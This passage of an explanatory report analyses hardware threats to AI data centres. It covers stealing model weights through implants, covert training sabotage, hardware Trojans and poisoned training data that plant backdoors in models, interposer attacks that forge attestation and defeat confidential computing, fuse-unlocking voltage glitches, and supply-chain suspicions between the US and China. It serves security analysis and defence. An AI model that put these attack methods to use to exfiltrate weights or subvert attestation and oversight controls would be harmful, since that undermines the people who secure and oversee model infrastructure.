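A password for the storage system may be the most useful of these, because the attacker could use it to pose as an employee and download the weights over an ordinary connection. The implant would then have to send only a few bytes. The owner could still stop the theft by limiting large downloads or requiring a second person to approve them. A rival with plenty of its own accelerators might prefer the training code, which could help it build later models too.

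This arithmetic shows only which thefts are plausible. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated stealing a large model's weights through an implant or a hardware Trojan.

### Deliberate faults during training

A saboteur might want to delay a training run or make the finished model worse without anyone suspecting an attack, and ordinary hardware faults would make the sabotage somewhat easier to hide. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It attributed six of them to silent data corruption, the unflagged arithmetic errors described earlier. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two, which is close to Meta's rate of one every nine days.

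A few deliberate errors could go unnoticed among these. If a clean run has six detected errors on average, and they occur independently, about a quarter of clean runs would have eight or more. An attacker who added two would be unlikely to arouse suspicion. Adding ten would be riskier, because only about one clean run in 2,000 would have 16 or more. But the operator of a new cluster may not know its normal error rate, and could blame even a large increase on a bad batch of chips. Both companies' figures come from older hardware and exclude errors that nobody noticed.

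An attacker can hide the cause of a fault more easily than the fault itself. Google described finding faulty machines by repeating calculations and by testing idle machines for errors. If one accelerator had a Trojan that corrupted results, these checks might identify it as defective. The operator would then replace it, which would end the attack even if nobody discovered the Trojan. A Trojan present in every accelerator could escape these checks.

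An undetected error may also do little damage. Large training runs divide the examples among many groups of accelerators and average their gradients. In a simple form of training, each step changes the weights *θ* as follows:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*

Here *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the gradients from *n* groups, and *η* sets the size of the step. An error *e* in one group's gradient changes the weights by *ηe*/*n*, so averaging over 1,000 groups shrinks its effect by a factor of 1,000. Random errors also partly cancel out. If one occurs at each of 10,000 steps, their combined effect is typically about 100 (√10,000) times that of a single error, compared with 10,000 times if they all push in the same direction.

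A saboteur would therefore do best with small errors in a consistent, harmful direction. But that direction depends on the model's weights, which change throughout training, so a small circuit would have trouble working it out. Large errors need less planning, but they can make the model's performance drop suddenly. The operator would probably notice and restart from an earlier saved version.

Experiments show that one well-placed error can badly damage a finished model. Red Hot Cyber's *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card using Rowhammer, a technique that rapidly and repeatedly accesses one part of a memory chip to change bits in nearby parts. Changing a single bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. In a common 16-bit format, changing the top bit of the exponent can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. The attack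 exploited a weakness in ordinary memory, but a Trojan could be designed to cause the same error. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, cites GPU memory attacks as one reason AI security must cover more than software.

A collapse to less than 1 per cent would be obvious during training, so it isn't a good example of quiet sabotage. A tampered DPU might be more useful to an attacker, since it could alter some of the training examples on their way to the accelerators. Researchers have shown that altered examples can teach a model a backdoor. The backdoor would be in the weights, so it would remain when the owner moved the model to clean hardware, though a scanner for ordinary backdoors might find it.

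Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated either kind of sabotage on a large model. The data on silent errors come from accidental faults in very large training runs, while the data on deliberate faults come from experiments on much smaller models that were already trained. Together they make it plausible that a few deliberate errors could pass as ordinary ones, but not that those errors would noticeably harm the finished model.

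### From image classifiers to language models

The three hardware Trojans described above attacked image classifiers, which pick one answer from a short list. A language model chooses one token, a word or part of a word, from a list of many thousands, and repeats this for every token it writes. HAMLOCK's payload always raises the same score, so in a language model it would insert the same token repeatedly for as long as the trigger lasted. To produce a believable false paragraph, a Trojan would have to influence a long series of choices. But changing one token can be enough if the model is answering yes or no, or deciding whether to approve a payment.

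The trigger would also have to work differently, because HAMLOCK's square always covers the same pixels, while a phrase can appear anywhere in a text and the surrounding words affect the model's activations. But an attacker could type a rare phrase into a public chatbot, which is easier than putting a pattern on a road sign.

A larger model doesn't necessarily require a larger change. Warnecke and colleagues also tried their method on a face-recognition model with more than 10 million weights they could change, and they needed to change only five. They ran this test in software, so the result doesn't reflect the losses they saw on a real device, and the model still only had to choose one answer from a list.

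Finding the right weights inside the hardware could be harder. The Trojan that Warnecke's team built recognises them by their memory addresses, but the weights of a large language model are spread over many accelerators, and their addresses may change when the operator updates the software. HAMLOCK assumes the attacker controls the software that assigns neurons to circuits. That assumption is reasonable for the maker of a custom chip, but less so for a foundry employee who tampers with a GPU. Amgain and colleagues explicitly leave GPUs out of their study.

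Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's creators, expects its method of monitoring activations to carry over to language models on custom chips, with different payloads. He told Help Net Security that his team was working on such attacks (*A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, June 2026). His expectation is plausible because language models are also built from layers of neurons, but it is still a forecast, not a published result.

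The evidence for attacks through a server's memory is much more direct, because Eclypsium used them to change language models' answers. These attacks also avoid many of the Trojan's difficulties. An attacker who controls a DPU can run ordinary software to find the weights, calculate a change and adapt it to a new version of the model. A hidden circuit would have to do this with a few gates and very little memory, or rely on someone outside to send new instructions.

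## Does encrypting a model while it runs protect it from the machine?

Confidential computing means running a program in a part of the processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out the machine's operator. It can block many of the attacks through a server's memory described above, including those that start from a malicious data processing unit (DPU). But in 2025 and 2026 researchers defeated it on Intel and AMD servers by placing a device between a memory module and its slot. These devices cost about $50 to $1,000. Confidential computing also can't protect a model from a hardware Trojan inside the processor or GPU that runs it.

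### How the owner decides to release the weights

A model can stay encrypted on disk, but a server has to decrypt it to run it. Anyone who controls the operating system can then normally copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor its own secret key. The chip uses this key, or others derived from it, to sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's certificates.
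2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's own operating system never has.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the software that the virtual machine loads. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and records its own firmware and settings.
4. The processor and the GPU each send a signed report to the model's owner, who checks the signatures and compares the contents with the expected values. This is attestation.
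5. If everything matches, the owner sends the key to the encrypted model file. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects single programs. NVIDIA brought this kind of protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the version on the newer Blackwell chips, which also encrypts the links between GPUs. The Blackwell version protects the weights, the prompts and the model's answers on the CPU, in GPU memory and on every connection between them.

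*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on Hopper, this protection barely slowed work that was mostly calculation, but it did slow work that moved a lot of data to and from the GPU.

### What the owner still has to trust

*PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large AI models, describes the usual assumptions for Intel TDX. The attacker controls the host machine, including its disks, plug-in devices and the software that manages virtual machines. The owner must trust the CPU, the Intel software that enforces the protection, and the GPU. A baseboard management controller (BMC) or DPU with malicious firmware should therefore be able to read only encrypted data, and should be unable to rewrite the weights as Eclypsium's researchers did. It could still switch the server off, because the protection doesn't cover loss of service.

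Encryption doesn't keep out a hardware Trojan that is already inside one of the trusted chips. The Trojan that Warnecke's team built swaps weights after they enter the accelerator, which has to use them in decrypted form. Attestation wouldn't expose it, since the signed report covers firmware and settings but not the chip's transistors. A weakened random-number generator like the one Becker's team designed could do even more damage if the processor used it to generate memory encryption keys, because the attacker could guess them.

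Attestation proves that a genuine chip signed the report, but provides little evidence about the parts around the chip. Ledger's "Genuine Check" for its wallets had the same limit.

On servers with several GPUs, the customer also has to trust the operator to connect the GPUs correctly. The operator of a Blackwell B300 server can divide its GPUs among customers in groups of one, two, four or eight, which share the switches that connect them. A program called the Fabric Manager sets up these switches. *The Serialized Bridge* explains that a customer can verify the CPU's report and the GPU's confidential mode, but can't yet get signed evidence of which Fabric Manager is running or how it has programmed the switches. Encryption on the links should limit what a wrongly connected GPU could read.

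### Recognising data without decrypting it

Server processors encrypt memory in a way that always turns the same data at the same address into the same result, as long as the key stays the same:

*c* = *E*ₖ(*a*, *d*)

Here *d* is the data, *a* is its address, *k* is the secret key and *c* is the encrypted result. Suppose a program stores the following words, and an observer can see only the last column:

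| Moment | Address | Word stored | Encrypted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | yes | Q7 |
| 2 | 5 | no | M2 |
| 3 | 5 | yes | Q7 |
| 4 | 6 | yes | D4 |

The observer can tell that the third word is the same as the first without knowing the key. If the observer learns that Q7 means "yes" at address 5, they can recognize "yes" every time Q7 appears there again. The "yes" at address 6 looks different because the encryption also uses the address.

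This works best when the data can take only a few values. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 random bytes have 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to list. Most of a model's weights would be hard to read this way, so an attacker would do better to look for a place where a program handles a secret in small, predictable pieces. But a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights from patterns in encrypted data.

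Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers avoided the problem by mixing into the encryption a value that changed at every write, so the same data looked different each time it was encrypted. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers when it raised the amount of memory they could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel has since discontinued the personal-computer version, partly because it was slow. Changing the encryption method on servers now would require new circuits in the processor.

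### Interposers that defeated the protection

An interposer is a small board placed between a chip or memory module and its socket to read or change the signals passing between them. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that each used an interposer.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changes the address signals so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. The processor grants access by address, so an attacker allowed to use one address can reach data that belongs to the other. The team had used the same idea in 2024 with BadRAM. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) say in *BadRAM* that the earlier attack cost about $10 and needed access to a memory module only once. Intel and AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM gets past that check because it can create the duplicates while the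 server is running.

cysecstream (2026) reproduces the team's conference abstract, which puts the cost of the device at $50. On Intel SGX, the researchers could read and write protected memory and extracted a key used for attestation. On AMD SEV-SNP, they bypassed attestation. Battering RAM works with DDR4, an older type of server memory.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targets DDR4 but only listens to the signals. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000 and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes.

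The same group then adapted the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. An earlier research project had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000. They used the interposer to watch an Intel program sign an attestation report. To calculate the signature, the program looks up values in a small table, and successive parts of the secret key determine which entry it reads each time. The researchers recognised the entries by their encrypted form and worked out the key from the order in which the program read them.

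With that key, they could sign a false report for any software on any processor and make it appear to come from a fully updated Intel machine. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's latest servers. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted data from the software managing the virtual machines, but it didn't prevent this because the interposer reads the data directly from the wires.

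*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers, though the researchers didn't break into an NVIDIA GPU. They forged the Intel attestation report and combined it with a genuine NVIDIA one from a different computer. The check accepted the pair, although the AI software was running without any protection. A model owner who relied on this check would have sent the weights to a machine whose operator could copy them.

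*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a different attack on DDR5, using an interposer that blocks chosen writes. The memory module discards the new data, and the interposer suppresses the error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. When the processor reads that address again, it gets the old data, which still decrypts correctly. For example, a program that had recorded a user's logout might later read that the user was still logged in.

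Encrypting the same data differently each time wouldn't stop this alone. The processor would also need to check that the data is the latest version, a property called freshness. On Intel TDX, the researchers exploited the lack of a freshness check to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that the effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited and that the interposer cost less than $200.

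| Attack | Memory | Cost of device | What the device does | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects addresses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads signals | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads signals | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA's attestation indirectly |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Blocks writes | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent |

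Both attacks require control of the server's software as well as a cheap device. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. The researchers could watch only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they altered the kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel. A dishonest operator already has such control over the software, but a burglar probably doesn't.

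### An interposer fitted before delivery

The researchers installed these devices on their own machines. If an attacker secretly fitted one before the server reached its buyer, the device would be a hardware implant. The attacker could do this while assembling or repairing the server, or by intercepting it in transit.

The TEE.fail set-up would make a poor implant because an owner might notice it. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that DDR5 interposers built before DDRop needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down. DDRop is a compact board that a person can install in minutes, and it runs at the memory's normal speed. An inspector who looked at the memory slots might still see it, unless the attacker had built the same circuit into a memory module. The attacker would also need a way to control the server's software after delivery, perhaps through altered BMC firmware.

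Someone who intercepted a server might not have to leave anything inside it. WireTap extracted an attestation key in 45 minutes. An attacker could do the same during shipping, remove the interposer and send the server on. An inspection on arrival would find no added part and no altered firmware, but the attacker could forge the server's attestation reports for as long as model owners accepted its key. To get the weights, the attacker would still have to trick the owner into sending them to the wrong machine. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this whole sequence.

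### Whether physical attacks count

Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its server memory encryption does not cover physical attacks with an interposer. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position for DDR5 and lists the platforms concerned as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

AMD takes the same view. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company won't release a fix for the Battering RAM team's findings, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says it won't release one for TEE.fail either.

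Chuang and colleagues don't dispute what the manuals say, but they object that many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone anywhere join with a machine that passes attestation. The researchers broke the protection of several such services, including one that processes millions of dollars a month. Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven said that even the most advanced confidential computing is "still vulnerable if an attacker has limited physical access to a server's motherboard".

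Both positions are reasonable, but the manufacturers' position is less reassuring to an AI company than it may appear. If a model runs in a guarded building, its owner can plausibly rule out a stranger tampering with the server there. But guards don't help if the server was altered before it arrived, or if the model's owner wants protection from the company that employs the guards.

As a partial defence, Intel's newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against address redirection, the method Battering RAM uses. But Intel told Chuang's team that it couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The team therefore expects interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

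Some services now check where a machine is, or send secrets only to approved processors in buildings they consider secure. Intel likewise suggests that operators identify the processors they control. These checks would stop an attacker who copied a key from an unrelated second-hand server, but not necessarily one who copied it from an approved server on its way to the data centre, because the forged report would appear to come from an approved processor.

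Manufacturers sometimes defend against attacks they have called out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released firmware to counter another attack that needs physical access and could let an intruder run code on the security processor inside its server chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the fixes as an extra layer of defence. AMD could respond this way because this problem was fixable in firmware.

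### Attacks that need no added device

In 2026, other researchers defeated confidential computing on AMD processors without physical access to the server. Their attack, Fabricked, targets the way the processors direct memory traffic during start-up and worked every time, Tom's Hardware reports. A malicious cloud operator could use it to read and change the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation. AMD issued firmware updates.

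*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more lasting problem on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A firmware update can block their method, but anyone who has already copied the secret still has it. An attacker who had access to a server before its sale could therefore use the secret long after the new owner installed the update.

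Encryption also doesn't hide which addresses a program uses. Researchers watched the order of memory accesses on a machine protected by Intel TDX while a language model split its input into tokens, and used that order to recover users' prompts.

### Memory inside the chip's package

None of the interposers described here read a GPU's own memory, which is inside the accelerator's package and has no slot for an interposer board. De Meulemeester and Wilke list this kind of close integration and stronger encryption as the two thorough defences against their attacks. However, a package with integrated memory can hold only a limited amount, and the owner can't easily change that amount.

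Tapping these connections would probably require opening the package or tampering with it during assembly. Opening a finished package without damaging it would be far harder than unplugging a memory module. A packaging firm is in a better position because it makes the connections.

The weights also pass through other parts of the server on their way to the GPU. TEE.fail made GPU attestation unreliable by attacking the CPU's memory, which in many servers is still on plug-in modules. Memory inside the GPU package therefore protects the weights only if the check that decides which machine receives them is reliable.

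### Chips that detect tampering

In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a family of chips with built-in sensors to detect physical attacks. The chips combine ordinary processors with circuits that the customer can reconfigure, and AMD aims them at military systems, finance and data-centre networking. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, which leaves bare silicon on top. An attacker who removes the lid and thins the chip can use near-infrared light to watch the transistors switch, or use a laser to disturb them.

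Versal TR has a second piece of silicon bonded over this exposed side. This cover monitors the chip for attacks and prevents it from starting if someone tampers with the cover or removes it. Such covers have usually been expensive and custom-made. AMD says that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof", and no outsider has tested the design, because AMD doesn't expect to supply samples until the second half of 2027.

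The announcement doesn't affect AMD's server processors, whose threat model still excludes physical attacks. The cover also wouldn't detect an interposer on the memory wires, because the interposer never touches the processor. The cover would be more useful against someone trying to extract a secret key from the chip itself.

Versal TR also has better detectors for voltage glitches, which are brief, deliberate disturbances of a chip's power supply. A well-timed glitch can make a chip skip a security check or carry out an operation it should block. In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin used voltage glitches to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC server chips. When others reported a similar attack on a newer AMD desktop processor in 2025, AMD said the attack was outside the threat model.

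### A voltage glitch on an NVIDIA chip

A researcher who calls herself Kate claimed in November 2026 that she could use a voltage glitch to change permanent settings on NVIDIA's GA100, the chip in the A100 accelerator. The settings are stored in fuses, tiny connections that a factory burns to record a choice. NVIDIA locks some of them so they can't be burned later. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a small circuit board disturbs the chip's power supply during start-up, which lets Kate burn fuses that should be locked.

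She worked on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that contains the same chip as the A100, with most of its memory and some of its processing units switched off. She says she increased one card's memory from 8 to 80 gigabytes and got 120 to 126 processing units working, compared with 108 on a normal A100. In one test the card was about 1.2 times as fast as an A100. She did not test several features that matter in a data centre, and the fast link between GPUs wasn't fully working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the glitching board, which suggests that AI models can already help with this kind of work.

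Kate published her method after reporting it to NVIDIA, and says another researcher independently found the same flaw. NVIDIA has not commented publicly. The main evidence is still her own account, and she examined only ten cards.

Kate wanted to restore features, and the published results don't include stolen keys or a bypass of confidential computing. The GA100 is one generation older than Hopper, so it doesn't have NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs. But the flaw matters for tampering because an owner would expect locked fuses to stay as the factory left them. If a newer GPU had a similar weakness in the fuses that control its security settings, someone who handled it before delivery might switch off a protection permanently. Kate needed between one and 48 hours per card. An interceptor might have that long, and could then remove the glitching board before sending the card on.

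## Whose parts go into AI data centres, and who distrusts whom?

Companies from at least half a dozen countries supply the parts of an AI data centre. American researchers worry that China could tamper with some of those parts, and Chinese officials have suggested that a chip from the American company NVIDIA contains a backdoor. Both sides can explain how tampering might work, but neither appears to have publicly shown an altered part from an AI data centre.

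### Where the parts come from

| Part | Where the main suppliers are based | What a tampered one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | US designers, with factories mainly in Taiwan | Read weights and change results directly |
| Accelerator memory | South Korea and the US | Corrupt weights, though it needs another part to send them out |
| BMC chips | Taiwan | Take over the server through its firmware |
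| Boards and assembled servers | Taiwan and the US, with some factories in China | Read weights or change results through an implant or altered firmware |
| Optical network links | China and the US | Copy or corrupt unencrypted traffic |
| Power and cooling equipment | The US, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and China | Mainly interrupt service |

Some of these markets are very concentrated. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the memory that shares a package with an accelerator. ASPEED, whose chips Supermicro used in 2018, is the largest supplier of chips for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The Chinese company Innolight is among the largest makers of optical links. Chinese companies also make most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells, which many data centres use for backup power.

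A company's home country is only a rough guide to who could alter its products. A Chinese company may make its optical links in Thailand, and an American-branded server may contain a Taiwanese BMC chip on a board from a Chinese factory.

An optical link module plugs into a network card or switch and turns electrical signals into light. A large training run sends its gradients through thousands of these modules. A tampered module could corrupt or block the traffic, or copy it if it had a way to send the data out. If the servers encrypt the traffic first, the module can't read it but can still block it.

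Power and cooling equipment doesn't handle the model's data, but its failure can stop a server quickly. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 100 kilograms of water. If the loop can't release heat while the rack keeps running, the water warms by about 0.29 °C per second, or 30 °C in less than two minutes. The accelerators would normally slow down or switch off to protect themselves, so the failure would probably cause lost time rather than destroy chips.

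A tampered power supply might also leak a little information to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from power use or radio emissions. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) believe today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, which they discuss in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson list attacks on power and cooling as a cause of lost service. But they leave the building's control systems and supply chain to a separate project, so the draft offers little guidance on pumps, transformers or batteries. They note that no established security standard exists specifically for AI data centres.

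### Moving production out of China

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich interviewed or consulted 21 security experts and concluded that Chinese-made components are especially risky. They want the US Commerce Department, with help from the defence and homeland security departments, to map which parts of AI data centres come from China. Commerce would then discourage the use of those parts. It could restrict Chinese equipment inside the United States under its powers over foreign information technology, and attach conditions when it lets foreign data centres buy American chips.

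IAPS gives two reasons for the change: a Chinese supplier could tamper with a part before delivery, and China could stop supplying it. Moving production would reduce the second danger even if every Chinese part were free of tampering.

Moving production would do less to prevent tampering after goods leave the factory, as happened with the US embassy's typewriters and the network equipment that the NSA intercepted. IAPS also accepts that products made outside China may be vulnerable. A buyer with a limited budget would do best to start with parts that handle unencrypted data or control other parts, such as BMCs and network equipment, and leave cooling pipes until later.

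### Sharing a building with a stranger

Many companies rent space for their servers in buildings shared with other tenants, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman say in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that more than 90 per cent of public data centres work this way and that they hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Shah formerly worked on national security at the US Commerce Department.

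Shah and Feldman argue that an American company could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese tenant that has to obey China's intelligence laws. A tenant or maintenance worker could plant a listening device nearby or replace a part with an altered one without having to break into the building. Contractors often swap servers in these buildings, so the work might not attract attention. Landlords rarely reveal who their other tenants are, and customers have little choice because there is almost no vacant space.

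The argument is plausible, but Shah and Feldman don't give an example of a tenant who has done this. They mention that US officials closed a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2024, but the officials did so because they feared surveillance, not because they had found it. The largest training clusters tend to fill whole buildings, so the danger is probably greater for smaller developers, and for large ones that rent space abroad to answer users' requests.

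According to Guo and Tomlinson, operators sometimes divide a single accelerator among several customers. If nobody clears its memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read data the previous one left there. Other operators rent out whole servers and give each customer full control, which may let a malicious customer alter the start-up firmware.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among three groups. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard its machines against both. Inspecting hardware on arrival protects the operator from a dishonest supplier, but doesn't help the users or the model's owner if the operator is dishonest.

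### Diverted and second-hand servers

US rules limit which AI chips companies may sell to China. Smugglers get around these rules by sending servers through other countries. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert American technology worth about $2.5 billion (the Romanian article *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*).

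A smuggled server is a good target for tampering. It passes through extra warehouses and companies, some of which may repack it or change its labels. The final buyer can't easily ask the manufacturer to check the serial number, because asking would expose the purchase. A US agency that discovered a smuggling route could alter the servers in transit, so Chinese buyers of smuggled servers have particular reason to worry.

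A buyer of legally resold equipment is in a better position, since the manufacturer may be willing to confirm the equipment's history and provide clean firmware. But the previous owner had unlimited time alone with the machine, which might be enough to change a card's locked settings with a voltage glitch.

### China's accusation about the H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 in late 2023 as a slower accelerator that it could sell in China under US export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit documents about them.

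The regulator gave two grounds for its suspicion, according to the statement in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025): US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already "mature". It did not name the experts or describe a test of an H20.

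The lawmakers' proposal is weak evidence about this chip. Two members of Congress introduced their bill in May 2025, about a year and a half after NVIDIA designed the H20, and Congress had not passed it. The experts' supposed claim is about what NVIDIA could build, so even if it is true, it doesn't show that NVIDIA put either function in the H20.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, claimed that NVIDIA's chips could have a hardware backdoor for remote shutdown. According to Tech Edition (2025), the account cited a 1992 American surveillance initiative and the May 2025 bill. The initiative and the bill may explain why Chinese buyers are wary, but they aren't evidence of a backdoor in the H20's circuits or firmware. The newspaper People's Daily asked NVIDIA for "convincing security proofs", Notebookcheck reports.

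NVIDIA denied that its chips contained a backdoor for remote access or control (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the denial in August. NVIDIA had a strong commercial reason to deny it, since it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. Like Supermicro in 2018, it also faced a demand to prove that something didn't exist.

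A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, who was sceptical of the accusation. The reader adds that a hidden location device would have trouble working because metal racks and buildings block radio signals. This is a fair objection to a satellite receiver or radio transmitter, but a chip could also report over the server's ordinary network connection unless the owner blocked outgoing traffic.

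China is well placed to test its own accusation. Its laboratories can buy H20s, record their servers' network traffic and examine the firmware. A chip that shut down in response to an outside command would be strong evidence, especially if another laboratory could repeat the test. The regulator wanted to warn Chinese buyers, so it had a reason to publish any such result.

By this standard, the H20 accusation is unproven, and so is the suspicion that Chinese suppliers have already tampered with parts for American AI data centres. Both are based on what a government could make its companies do. Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro had somewhat more support, because witnesses described particular machines, although nobody presented one.

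### Trackers in American shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers diverting chips to China. Its main sources, two people with direct knowledge of the practice, said that it applied only to shipments under investigation (The Nation (Thailand)'s *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025)).

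Five people in the server supply chain knew about location trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. They didn't know who had installed the trackers or at what point in the journey. Some trackers were as large as a smartphone. The installers usually hid them in the packaging but sometimes put them inside the servers (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*).

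A tracker in a cardboard box doesn't alter the server, but one hidden inside the case would count as a hardware implant, even though it could report a location without connecting to the motherboard. Nobody in the Reuters account claimed that the trackers read data or changed how the servers worked.

The US government had not officially confirmed the use of trackers when the reports appeared. The evidence for them is still better than the evidence for an H20 backdoor, because seven people in different positions described them. It also makes Chinese fears of interdiction more reasonable, because someone who can open a server to hide a tracker could, with more skill and time, install something worse. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

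### Restrictions on each other's equipment

Most of the recent American restrictions are meant to keep computing power from China, not to guard against tampered hardware. China's restrictions are harder to interpret because the Chinese government has rarely explained them.

| Date | Government | What it did | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | US | Blocked H20 sales to China, then allowed them | Limit China's computing power |
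| Summer 2025 | China | Reportedly told companies to avoid the H20 | Security, and perhaps support for Chinese chips |
| Early 2026 | US | Shelved a draft limit on Chinese equipment in US data centres | The limit was meant to protect those data centres |
| Early 2026 | China | Reportedly blocked H200 imports at customs | Not explained |
| November 2026 | US | Required licences for advanced chips going to five more countries | Limit China's access through other countries |

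In summer 2025, Chinese authorities sent a range of companies notices discouraging use of Nvidia's H20 chip, most strongly for government and national security work, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025)). That pattern fits a real fear of backdoors, since government computers hold the most sensitive data, but it also fits an attempt to give Chinese chipmakers reliable customers.

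The Trump administration allowed NVIDIA to sell the H200, a faster accelerator, to approved Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officials had stopped shipments and that officials had told technology companies to buy the chip only when necessary. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200* adds that the officials gave no reason and that Reuters could not immediately confirm the report.

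The American conditions for the sale gave Chinese buyers another reason to be cautious. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, but Washington required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they went to China. This allowed the government to charge a 25 per cent tariff, but it also put the chips in American custody. No public evidence suggests that anyone altered them there.

The US Commerce Department drafted a rule, similar to what IAPS had proposed, against selling Chinese equipment for use in US data centres. Shah and Feldman say the administration dropped it to avoid angering Beijing after a dispute over rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. Two earlier efforts had also failed. One would have made cloud companies check who was training models on their servers, and the other set security conditions for storing model weights, including separate servers.

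### How a chip could prove where it is

The Chip Security Act would require companies to be able to check where exported AI chips are. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods. Inspectors could visit the data centre and count the chips, or an American company that controls the chips could certify that none are missing. The chip could also answer a message from a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location.

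In a typical version of this last method, the landmark server sends a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. The chip can't be farther away than

*d* = *vt*/2

where *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre. The formula divides by two because the signal has to travel both ways.

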